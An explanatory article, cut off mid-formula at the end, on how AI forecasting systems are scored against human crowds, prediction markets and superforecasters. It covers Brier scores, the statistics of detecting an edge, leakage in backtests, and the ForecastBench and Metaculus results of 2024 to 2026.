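# Where AI forecasters can beat the crowd, and what that shows about their abilities

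## How forecasters are scored against a crowd, and when a crowd can be beaten

An AI forecaster is a computer system, usually built on one or more language models, that gives probabilities or numerical estimates for future events, such as the probability that a government will fall by June or the number of patients a country's hospitals will admit next week. A program called a scaffold normally has the model search for news, make several forecasts and combine them. Researchers judge these systems mostly by comparing their forecasts with a crowd forecast, which combines many people's judgments into one.

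AI forecasters have improved quickly. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites two early results. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not do significantly better in a live tournament than someone answering 50% to every question. A year later, the combined forecast of twelve language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. By late 2026, AI forecasters match the best human forecasters on several tests and trail them on others. How much a win shows about an AI's ability depends on who was in the crowd, how many questions the contest had, and whether the AI could have seen the answers.

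### Crowds of different strength

The easiest crowd to assemble is a group of volunteers, and researchers take the median of their forecasts. A panel of superforecasters, people who have forecast far better than most participants in large studies, is much harder to beat. The forecasting platform Metaculus selects professional forecasters, called Pros, as its human benchmark. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and observers commonly read a price of 62 cents as a 62% probability. Companies and governments also have crowd forecasts, such as the average of stock analysts' earnings estimates and the official forecast of a hurricane's track.

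A median counts every participant equally, while a market price gives more weight to traders who put up more money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews laboratory markets and notes that accurate pricing often depends on a small group of "marginal traders" who correct everyone else's biases. Ten good traders may therefore be enough to produce an excellent price in a market with five hundred careless ones, provided the ten have money and the market has liquidity (room to trade without moving the price much). The median forecast of five hundred careless volunteers has no such correction. A market with hardly any traders, though, can be easier to beat than either panel of experts. So an AI forecaster that beats a median of volunteers may still lose to a busy market, and beating a market with hardly any traders doesn't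 show whether it could beat the Pros.

### The Brier score, the skill score and calibration

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

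Forecasters do best under this rule by stating what they believe. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states s, the expected score is

(s − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when s equals p. Take an event with a true chance of 0.7. An honest forecaster expects 0.21. One who exaggerates to 0.9 expects 0.25, no better than someone who answers 0.5 without looking at the question.

No forecaster can remove the second term, p(1 − p), which varies widely between sets of questions. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A raw Brier score of 0.10 could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with fifty coin-toss questions and fifty rare events. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no insight into the coin tosses averages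 about 0.125. Another, who has no special knowledge of the rare events but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and looks clearly better.

Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes much of this problem. The Brier skill score is one minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the crowd's, so a positive score means the forecaster beat the crowd. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, reports a Brier score of 0.076 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.096 for the median forecast of the general public. The superforecasters therefore had a skill score of 1 − 0.076/0.096, or about 0.21, against the public. An AI forecaster scoring 0.085 on those questions would have had a skill score of +0.11 against the public and −0.12 against the superforecasters, so whether it beat the crowd would depend on which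 crowd was used. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system from the hedge fund Bridgewater, separates such comparisons, with one set of tests drawn from ForecastBench and another from a liquid prediction market.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on seven in ten of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated with little effort. Paleka and colleagues give the example of electing a pope from 100 cardinals. Someone who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecast is useless. Someone who gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each, with the eventual pope among the five, is worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true rather than one in ten.

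The Brier score correctly ranks the informed forecaster, at 0.0085, ahead of the lazy one, at 0.0099, and a decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 shows why. The score equals the uncertainty in the questions, plus the forecaster's calibration error, minus resolution, which is Murphy's term for how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. For the cardinals, the uncertainty is 0.0099. The informed forecaster's calibration error adds about 0.0005 to that, and its resolution subtracts 0.0019. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply the same decomposition to a contest with a market. Prices in busy markets are already close to calibrated, so an AI forecaster can beat them only if its advantage in resolution is larger than its own calibration error.

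### Why an average is hard to beat

Suppose three people give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.1167. Their mean forecast is 0.7, with a squared error of 0.09. The difference, 0.0267, is exactly the spread of the three forecasts, the average squared distance from their own mean. This holds for any numbers at all:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread.

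The spread cannot be negative, so the average forecast is never worse than its members are on average, and it is better whenever they disagree. The identity is exact for means. A median or a market price usually behaves similarly, but this isn't guaranteed. To beat a crowd, a single forecaster has to be better than its average member by more than the spread. Scaffolds that average several runs of a language model benefit in the same way, but they gain little if the runs produce similar forecasts.

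A crowd can beat most of its members and still be inaccurate. Nobre and Fontanari (2020), in *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds*, asked students in São Paulo to guess three quantities. The mean guess for the length of a paper strip was 1.8% too low. For the candies in a jar it was 531 when there were 636, and for the pages of a book it was 561 when there were 784, which is 28% too low. In all three tasks the mean beat most of the individuals. But the students tended to guess low, and averaging cancels errors only when some guesses are too high and others too low. For the candies, a single guess picked at random was more likely to be within 5% of the truth than the mean of twenty or more guesses. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) concludes more generally that the identity does not guarantee that the collective estimate is the better choice.

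Real crowds can still forecast very well. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small market run by academics, with 964 polls over five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the result 74% of the time, and its election-eve forecasts were off by an average of 1.33 percentage points. An AI forecaster can therefore beat a crowd in two ways, by knowing something that almost nobody in the crowd knows or by avoiding an error that almost everybody in it makes.

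### How many questions it takes

Suppose the AI's probability p is exactly right and the crowd's forecast is q. The AI's expected gain in Brier score is (p − q)² per question. The standard deviation of that gain, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov prove in slightly different notation, is

2|p − q| √(p(1 − p)).

For a typical close question, let p be 0.5 and q be 0.6. The AI gains 0.11 on the crowd if the event does not happen and loses 0.09 if it does. Its expected gain is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gain is 0.1/√n, so it takes 400 questions for the expected gain to equal two standard errors. If the crowd is off by only 0.05, it takes 1,600.

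Thirty such questions are too few to show reliably which forecaster is better. Even if the AI gives the right probability every time and the crowd is always off by ten points, the crowd still wins about 29% of contests. With 400 questions, the AI's expected gain is about two standard errors, so its actual gain would still fall short of that mark in roughly half of contests.

An edge (the expected gain from using a forecast instead of the crowd's) is even harder to detect when the forecaster is not exactly right, as real forecasters are not. An AI forecaster that departs from the crowd can expect to gain only if the true probability is closer to its forecast than to the crowd's. If the true probability is midway between them, the expected gain is zero, but the noise is just as large. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that when the AI typically differs from the market by 0.15, an 80% chance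 of detecting an edge requires about 350 questions for an edge of 0.02, about 1,400 for 0.01 and more than 5,500 for 0.005. They expect gains of 0.01 to 0.03 over a busy market.

These figures assume independent questions, but the answers to forecasting questions are often correlated. Suppose that in September 2024 a system answers a hundred questions about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster averages over both outcomes, while a reckless one assumes a winner and about half the time comes out far ahead. Paleka and colleagues give a coin-tossing version in which, once the hidden outcome is fixed, one of the two reckless forecasters always has a better expected score than the honest one. When a leaderboard compares dozens of models, the top model is likely to owe part of its rank to a lucky bet of this kind.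 Paleka and colleagues propose testing on several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that one election cannot determine the whole ranking.

### What prices leave out

The efficient-market hypothesis gives economists a reason to doubt that anyone can beat a market for long. It holds, in Eugene Fama's words, that "at any time prices fully reflect all available information". If a contract trades at 40 cents when public evidence supports a 60% probability, traders will buy it until the price reaches 60 cents.

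*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) showed that prices cannot fully reflect the available information if it costs money to gather. If they did, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn as much from the price. But if nobody did research, prices would contain no information, and the first person to do some would make a profit. The market can therefore settle only into an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are wrong by enough that people can recover the cost of their research by correcting them.

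Their model has one risky asset. Part of its return is discoverable by anyone who pays a cost c, and part is pure chance. Traders who pay buy when the discoverable part is high, which pushes the price up. The others try to infer the news from the price, but the price also moves with random changes in supply, so they learn only some of it. As more traders pay, the price contains more of the news and paying becomes less worthwhile. The process stops when buyers and non-buyers of information are equally well off, and at that point

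(uncertainty given only the price) / (uncertainty given the research) = e^(2ac),

where uncertainty is the variance of the return and a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If a times c is 0.05, people who look only at the price face about 10% more variance than people who did the research. If c falls, the gap narrows.

The model needs the random supply because without it the price would immediately reveal the news. In real markets, much of this randomness comes from what Dow and Gorton describe as noise traders, people who trade for reasons other than information and whose losses make informed traders' profits possible.

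For an AI forecaster the important quantity is c. A person who spends a day reading about a provincial election needs to win more than a day's pay, and a market in which the most anyone can win is $200 will not provide it. A language model can do the reading for a few dollars or less. It can therefore profit from errors that were too small for people to bother with, until enough traders run similar systems and the errors shrink to the new, lower cost. The model implies several things about where AI forecasters should win first:

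- There should be room for an edge on low-attention questions, those on which few people or little money have worked. Researchers have measured mispricing in small prediction markets, and shares that analysts neglect are the stock-market counterpart.
- There should be room on data questions, which ask for the next values of a recorded series such as a price, a temperature or a count of armed clashes. No one reads thousands of series every morning, and a program can.
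- There should be room for minutes or hours after news breaks, before people have read it and traded on it.
- There should be little room where trading is heavy, because a large market repays even expensive research and people have already done it.
- There should be little room where the decisive facts are private, since cheap reading of public sources does not uncover them.

*ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026), which applies Grossman and Stiglitz's argument to prediction markets, gives an example of the advantage of private facts. In the hours before the US and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, six newly created Polymarket accounts bought "Yes" contracts at prices as low as ten cents and made about $1.2 million in total. An AI forecaster with access to every newspaper in the world would have been on the wrong side of that trade, or at best noticed the price moving and followed it.

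A price can stay wrong even when traders know it is wrong. Maresca gives the example of a contract priced at $0.50 whose true probability is 0.60. The expected profit is ten cents whether the event resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same money might have earned 50% in the stock market, so traders leave long-dated contracts like this alone. An AI forecaster could get a better Brier score than the market price on such a contract without being able to make a worthwhile profit.

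The other complication is that many crowds are not markets. When volunteers on a forecasting platform are collectively wrong, nobody earns anything by correcting them, so larger errors can persist than in a market. An agency that publishes an official forecast pays for research directly and may hold data that nobody else has. We can't use Grossman and Stiglitz's argument to infer how accurate either kind of forecast should be.

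### Backtests and leakage

The cleanest way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. That can take months or years, so developers who want to compare models sooner run backtests, which ask about past events while withholding later information from the forecaster. Backtests are vulnerable to leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the forecaster anyway. Paleka and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations of language-model forecasters and found several ways this can happen.

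One source of leaks is the model's own memory. Developers state a date after which a model has no training data, but only as guidance for users. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 replied that it knew of no meeting when asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. It might have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date does not reliably solve the problem, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models cannot dependably tell what date their knowledge comes from.

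Web search is a larger source of leaks. Most backtests let the AI search the web with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, fetching about a hundred pages for each through Google and asking only for pages from before the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, a page gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated old pages. Others showed newer links beside an old article, such as a 2016 piece on North Korean missiles whose sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023, which answered the question. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered another question.

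Leakage can greatly improve scores. On 93 questions from 2025, an open-weight OpenAI model had a Brier score of 0.11 with leaky pages, compared with 0.24 with clean pages and about the same with no pages. El Lahib and colleagues chose those questions because the answer appeared somewhere in the search results, so the difference shows the effect when every question is leaked, not the average over all questions. The same model also classified which pages were leaky, and its labels matched those of human readers only about three-quarters of the time.

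Developers have responded by combining several defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that screens the results for leaks, date limits on the forecaster's other tools, and a block on websites that announce the outcomes. Such filters don't fix a subtler problem, which is that search engines rank old pages using current information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which the pandemic made famous only a year later.

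In a backtest, the choice of question can itself reveal the answer. In 2021 it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest run in 2025 can include that question only because the answer is no, since a yes could not have been known before 2026. Paleka and colleagues count at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set and 10% in another that reveal their answers this way. Questions that a language model writes from old news reports have a related fault, because newspapers report what happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a named block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. A small language model from 2021, with no documents to read, correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the collection that question came from.

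A common check for leakage in a model's memory is to compare its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check does not work. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least thirty days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers, yet four of the five still showed the supposed sign of leakage. A model's training data is more informative about the months just after the cutoff than about later ones, so its scores decline over time even without leakage. Two other methods can work. One is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since the decline without leakage is gradual. The other is to compare the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they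 tested in five models that the simple check would have flagged.

Even a little leakage can improve a score substantially. Suppose that without leakage a model would forecast 0.6 for an event that happens, a squared error of 0.16. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. The gain is greatest on the questions that surprised the crowd, so leakage inflates the model's measured advantage over the crowd.

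Paleka and colleagues show that published systems might have scored worse without these faults, but they do not prove it for any particular system. Live questions remove leakage, but an AI forecaster that can search the web can still find the market price or the Metaculus median and repeat it. It will then look as good as the crowd without adding any information. Human forecasters can look at the price too, but they get no reward for matching it. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the AI the crowd's forecast and scoring only its edge over that forecast, so that an AI that copies the crowd gets zero.

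## ForecastBench: data series and prediction-market questions

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the only benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Every two weeks the institute releases new questions about events that have not happened yet, so the leakage that spoils backtests cannot occur. In July 2026 it announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The evidence is stronger for data questions than for market questions, where the AI systems can see the market's price and the human sample is small.

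### How a round works

Each round has 250 data questions and 250 market questions, all with yes-or-no answers. A program writes the data questions from templates, using data from ACLED, which counts protests, riots and armed clashes around the world; FRED and DBnomics, two collections of economic statistics; Yahoo Finance; and Wikipedia. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives examples from September 2025. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its recent 30-day average. Another asked whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

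Market questions are usually about a single event. ForecastBench takes them from prediction markets and forecasting platforms: Polymarket, Metaculus, Manifold and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Examples from the same round are whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September, and whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute chooses questions with a lot of trading, so few are the neglected kind on which an AI forecaster should most easily beat the market price.

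The institute sets the questions ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey people, but AI teams see them only in the last 24 hours. Each data question comes with the latest figure in its series, and each market question comes with the market price, or the platform's crowd forecast, from the day the institute set the questions. That price or forecast is ten days old by the deadline.

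Teams on the main ranking, the tournament leaderboard, may use the market price, web search, extra training or anything else. The institute also runs ordinary language models without tools or market prices and ranks them on a separate baseline leaderboard. A forecaster's overall score is the average of its score on data questions and its score on market questions.

### The superforecasters' only round

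*ForecastBench* collected its human forecasts in July 2024 from 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public. They answered 200 questions, 90 of them market questions. Each superforecaster received 20 questions at random and had nine days. From about halfway through, the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts, discuss them, and answer questions beyond their own 20. Each question received answers from at least three superforecasters, and from eight on average. The median of those answers became the panel's forecast.

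The superforecasters won clearly, with a Brier score of 0.096. The public scored 0.121 and the best language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. The superforecasters scored 0.118 to Claude's 0.138 on data questions and 0.074 to its 0.107 on market questions, even though Claude was given the market prices. The best model without the prices scored 0.136 overall. The lower human scores quoted earlier, 0.076 and 0.096, come from a larger set that includes questions about pairs of events, such as whether both will happen. People did not answer those, so the researchers calculated human forecasts by treating the two events as independent.

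Many of the market questions were still open when the researchers calculated these results. For those questions, they measured each forecast's distance from the latest crowd forecast, so that part of the score rewarded agreement with the crowd. By August 2026, only 57 of the 90 market questions had resolved, and those 57 make up half of the superforecasters' overall score.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

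No AI system on today's leaderboard has answered the questions that the superforecasters answered, so the institute has to adjust scores for question difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so someone who repeats the market price gets zero on every question. If the market price is 0.8 for an event that does not happen, the market's squared error is 0.64. A forecaster who said 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49 and an adjusted score of −0.15, which is better than the market's, although both were badly wrong.

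Data questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from everyone's results. It treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy and the question's difficulty, and finds the values that best fit the scores. This allows it to compare forecasters who answered different questions. If model A scored 0.02 worse than the superforecasters in 2024, and model B scored 0.03 better than model A on a different set of questions in 2025, then B is estimated to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters. An error in either comparison carries over to the result. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged this risk for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters.

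The market adjustment avoids such chains, but it assumes that markets were as accurate in 2024 as they are now. If they have improved since, perhaps because some traders now use AI, an AI forecaster in 2026 is being compared with more accurate markets than the superforecasters were. The adjustment would then understate the AI's ability.

### Data questions first, then market questions

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led on both kinds of question. Their overall adjusted Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

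AI systems caught up with the superforecasters on data questions first. The earliest signs came from a preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new submissions on data questions alone once at least 225 of their forecasts have resolved, usually after about ten days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it. By mid-April three of them had fallen back below, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a critique by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts. In May, AI systems matched the superforecasters on data questions. By mid-July, 17 submissions were ahead on the preliminary leaderboard, and the top three came from a company called Torchcast.

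The first two dates on a data question are 7 and 30 days ahead, so an early ranking made after ten days uses only the 7-day forecasts. The institute's own analysis suggests that early results mostly hold up, and it expects many of the 17 to stay ahead on data questions when they join the tournament leaderboard after 50 days.

Programs can read long series with little effort, so it is not surprising that they beat skilled forecasters on data questions first. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorologists have models for that. The 17 submissions beat skilled generalists at reading series, but ForecastBench doesn't compare them with the specialists who forecast those series for a living.

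Weeks later, on 16 July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that a system from the company Cassi and an anonymous submission had both ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers this the more significant result, since market questions often require judgment about new, one-off events.

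The institute tested whether the best AI systems differed from the superforecasters on the overall score. The one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, because with so few resolved human forecasts the test could easily miss a real difference.

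The institute gave similar caveats. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical method for comparing them with newer forecasts becomes less reliable over time. The ranking could also change as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### How the Cassi system works

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described an earlier version of Cassi's system in January 2026. It works in stages:

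1. A language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
2. The system searches the web for recent material and discards what is out of date or off the subject.
3. Several language models, at that time OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, each make a forecast.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces a single forecast.
5. On market questions, the system compares this forecast with the market price. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

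The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the superforecasters' 0.017 lead at the time. Cassi does not adjust its forecasts for calibration afterwards, because it found that current models are already well calibrated. By July the company had improved how the system gathers and organises information, but the stages were much the same.

In January, a simpler system from xAI, without Cassi's extra stages, tied with Cassi for second place behind the superforecasters. xAI gave a preview version of its Grok 4.20 model each question, let it search the web and run code, and averaged eight of its forecasts.

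A system with access to the market price can use it as evidence or simply repeat it. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on market questions, even though many of its competitors were newer. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that this was because its forecasts closely followed the prices in its prompt, with a correlation of 0.994. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. It could have done better by looking up the current price.

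### What copying the price would score

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by doing nothing except submitting the price it was shown. The calculation uses the scale on which ForecastBench has published its results since March 2026, the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

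On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. The Forecasting Research Institute first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest probabilities. After a reader objected, the institute conceded that the square root in the index breaks this property. The index and the Brier score still produce the same ranking.

The institute calculates a forecaster's index for market questions by taking their average adjusted score, adding back the market's average squared error, and applying the formula. On 11 August 2026, the market's error was 0.0769. Someone who always submitted the market price from the day forecasts were due would have an adjusted score of zero, and so an index of (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or about 72.3.

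The price in the prompt is ten days older and slightly less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus found both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Copying the older price therefore raises the Brier score by about 0.0076 and lowers the index to (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100, or 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
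|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price shown | 70.93 |
| Submitting the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The institute runs its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. Without the price, they did barely better than answering 50% every time. With it, they scored about 16 points higher, but still did worse than if they had just copied the price. These models had no scaffold like Cassi's, so their low score without the price doesn't show that a system with good search would do as badly. Nobody has published the same comparison for Cassi or the other outside entries.

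Of the 273 entries on the tournament leaderboard, 204 scored at or below the copier line. Dominus then statistically tested 527 entries, including many that are not on that leaderboard, each with at least 50 resolved market questions. The test resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to measure how much its average adjusted score depended on which questions it got. After a correction for running 527 tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

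Dominus describes the 442 as having lost to the price they were shown, which is slightly wrong because the adjusted score compares each entry with the newer price, from the due date. An entry that copied the older price would start 0.0076 behind the newer one, so some of the 442 may have done no worse than copying. The older price explains less of the shortfall for a system that can search the web, because it can look up a current price. The 527 entries also span 33 rounds, and many are models that newer ones have since replaced, so the count reflects the average entry more than the best systems.

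Only two entries come close to beating the market convincingly. Cassi's squared error was lower than the market's by 0.0220 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403 and a p-value of 0.004. The superforecasters' was lower by 0.0173, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354 and a p-value of 0.017. Neither result remains significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis began. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its benchmark in 2024. The argument is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had topped this same ranking, and the top entry among hundreds probably had some luck.

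Cassi's lead over the superforecasters is 0.0047, much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of about that size over a market can take more than 5,500 questions, and the superforecasters have 57. Cassi's first place on market questions is therefore little evidence that it is better than they are. The comparison with the market is more informative, because both sets of forecasts appear to contain information that the price leaves out.

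Dominus also looked for signs of copying among the leading entries. In one anonymous submission, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, and in several others the share was above 40%. This is weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because about half of the market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster will be close to the market. Human forecasters used the price too, including one superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

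The superforecasters' questions may have favored them, since forecasters generally find it easier to improve on a market when its forecast is uncertain. Dominus checked this by reweighting their results to match the AI entries' mix of questions. The superforecasters' advantage over the market rose only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

Dominus is a pseudonym, and the analysis appeared as a forum post that had received a single vote. It contains at least one factual error, dating a reply by Good Judgment to three weeks after the institute's July announcement instead of eight days. But the data come from the institute, the code is public, and the index values follow from the published formula. In response to questions from Dominus, the institute also confirmed that it uses the due-date price because tournament entries have tools, so a current price is a fair standard for them.

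### The dispute over the human benchmark

In April 2026 Good Judgment could cite a superforecaster lead of 80.3 to 75.8 over the nearest AI on market questions. By August the superforecasters had fallen to 75.6, though their forecasts hadn't changed. Most of this drop is an effect of the scale. Harder questions had resolved in the meantime, which raised the market's average error and lowered everyone's index. The order changed because a new version of Cassi arrived. Its name carries the date 10 May, and it passed the superforecasters on 29 June, 50 days later, when it first became eligible for the leaderboard.

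Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the reply to the July announcement, objected that the institute was comparing constantly improving machines with a "frozen" human benchmark. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch, who writes for Good Judgment, quotes the institute's confirmation that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common. Hatch wants both sides to answer the same questions at the same time, and reports that no leading AI lab has accepted Good Judgment's invitation to do so.

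The institute agrees that its comparison becomes less reliable each year. The main uncertainties are whether the difficulty adjustment makes the two periods properly comparable, and whether superforecasters have improved since 2024, for example by using AI themselves. The age of the forecasts does not in itself disadvantage the superforecasters, because they predicted the events of 2024 with the information available in 2024.

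Good Judgment's second objection, made in April, was that the superforecasters had not worked in teams. In July it wrote that they had worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". The July wording is fairer, because in the second half of the 2024 round the superforecasters could read one another's reasoning and discuss each question. Good Judgment's smallest commissions use at least 16 superforecasters per question, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives, and the company cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. A panel of eight with a few days for discussion is probably less accurate than one of these larger groups. However, the AI systems also submitted only one set of forecasts and could not revise it.

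When the Forecasting Research Institute shared its October 2025 results on a discussion forum, a reader complained of the opposite bias, because the institute was comparing one language model with the median of a crowd, which benefits from averaging. The leading systems have since removed much of that disadvantage by combining several models or several runs.

Good Judgment also disputes what counts as a market question. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone could settle these with a sports database or a temperature series, and Good Judgment calls them data questions "in market clothing". The institute labels questions only by where they came from. The temperature example supports the objection, since by mid-July the daily readings already contain much of the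 answer. The football example is less clear, because a database that settles who scored more goals may not help much in predicting it. If Cassi's advantage came mainly from questions like the temperature one, it would be the same advantage AI systems already had on data questions. The July announcement doesn't break down the results in a way that would show whether it did.

Developers have also had two years to study how the institute generates its data questions, so an AI team can build tools for each of the five sources in advance. The superforecasters saw the questions for the first time in 2024. The institute plans to introduce new data questions, which would show how much of the lead depends on this preparation.

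Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome. It sells human forecasts, owns the trademark on the word "Superforecaster", and is building AI forecasting tools. Most of its criticisms of the benchmark's design hold up when checked against the institute's publications. Its statement that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients cannot be checked this way, and the company says the sample is small.

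Others found the July results more persuasive. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changed that verdict to "close", citing ForecastBench among other evidence. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander cited the July announcement in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people, although the institute had claimed only probable parity.

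The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, in which people and current AI systems would answer the same questions for the first time since 2024. No results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment has said that a round run like the last one would update the comparison without fixing its design. If the round again had 90 market questions, a gap as small as Cassi's lead could also easily be due to chance.

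## The Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus already runs the kind of contest that Hatch wants, in which leading human forecasters and current AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Its tournament series, FutureEval, has compared the two six times since 2024. The professionals won every time, but their lead in both 2026 seasons was so small that it could have been due to chance.

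### How a season works

Metaculus calls the AI forecasters in its tournaments bots. Ben Wilson, the Metaculus engineer who runs the comparisons, describes the season of January to April 2026 in *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). That season had 173 bots, 111 from outside developers and the rest from Metaculus. A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed ninety minutes later. Of the 297 questions that counted, a little over half had yes-or-no answers, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Most of the others asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the rest were multiple choice. All of them resolved by May, so the tournament tests forecasts only a few months ahead.

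Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus picked at random from each week's list. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last ninety minutes of those three days and could not see what the Pros had said. Both bots and Pros could look up prediction market prices and other public forecasts.

Metaculus then combines each side into a team. The Pro team is all ten Pros. The bot team is the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros did not answer, because the ten best on the Pros' own questions would include some that had just been lucky on them. A team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts on yes-or-no questions and the average of their probability distributions on numeric questions.

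The head-to-head score on a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

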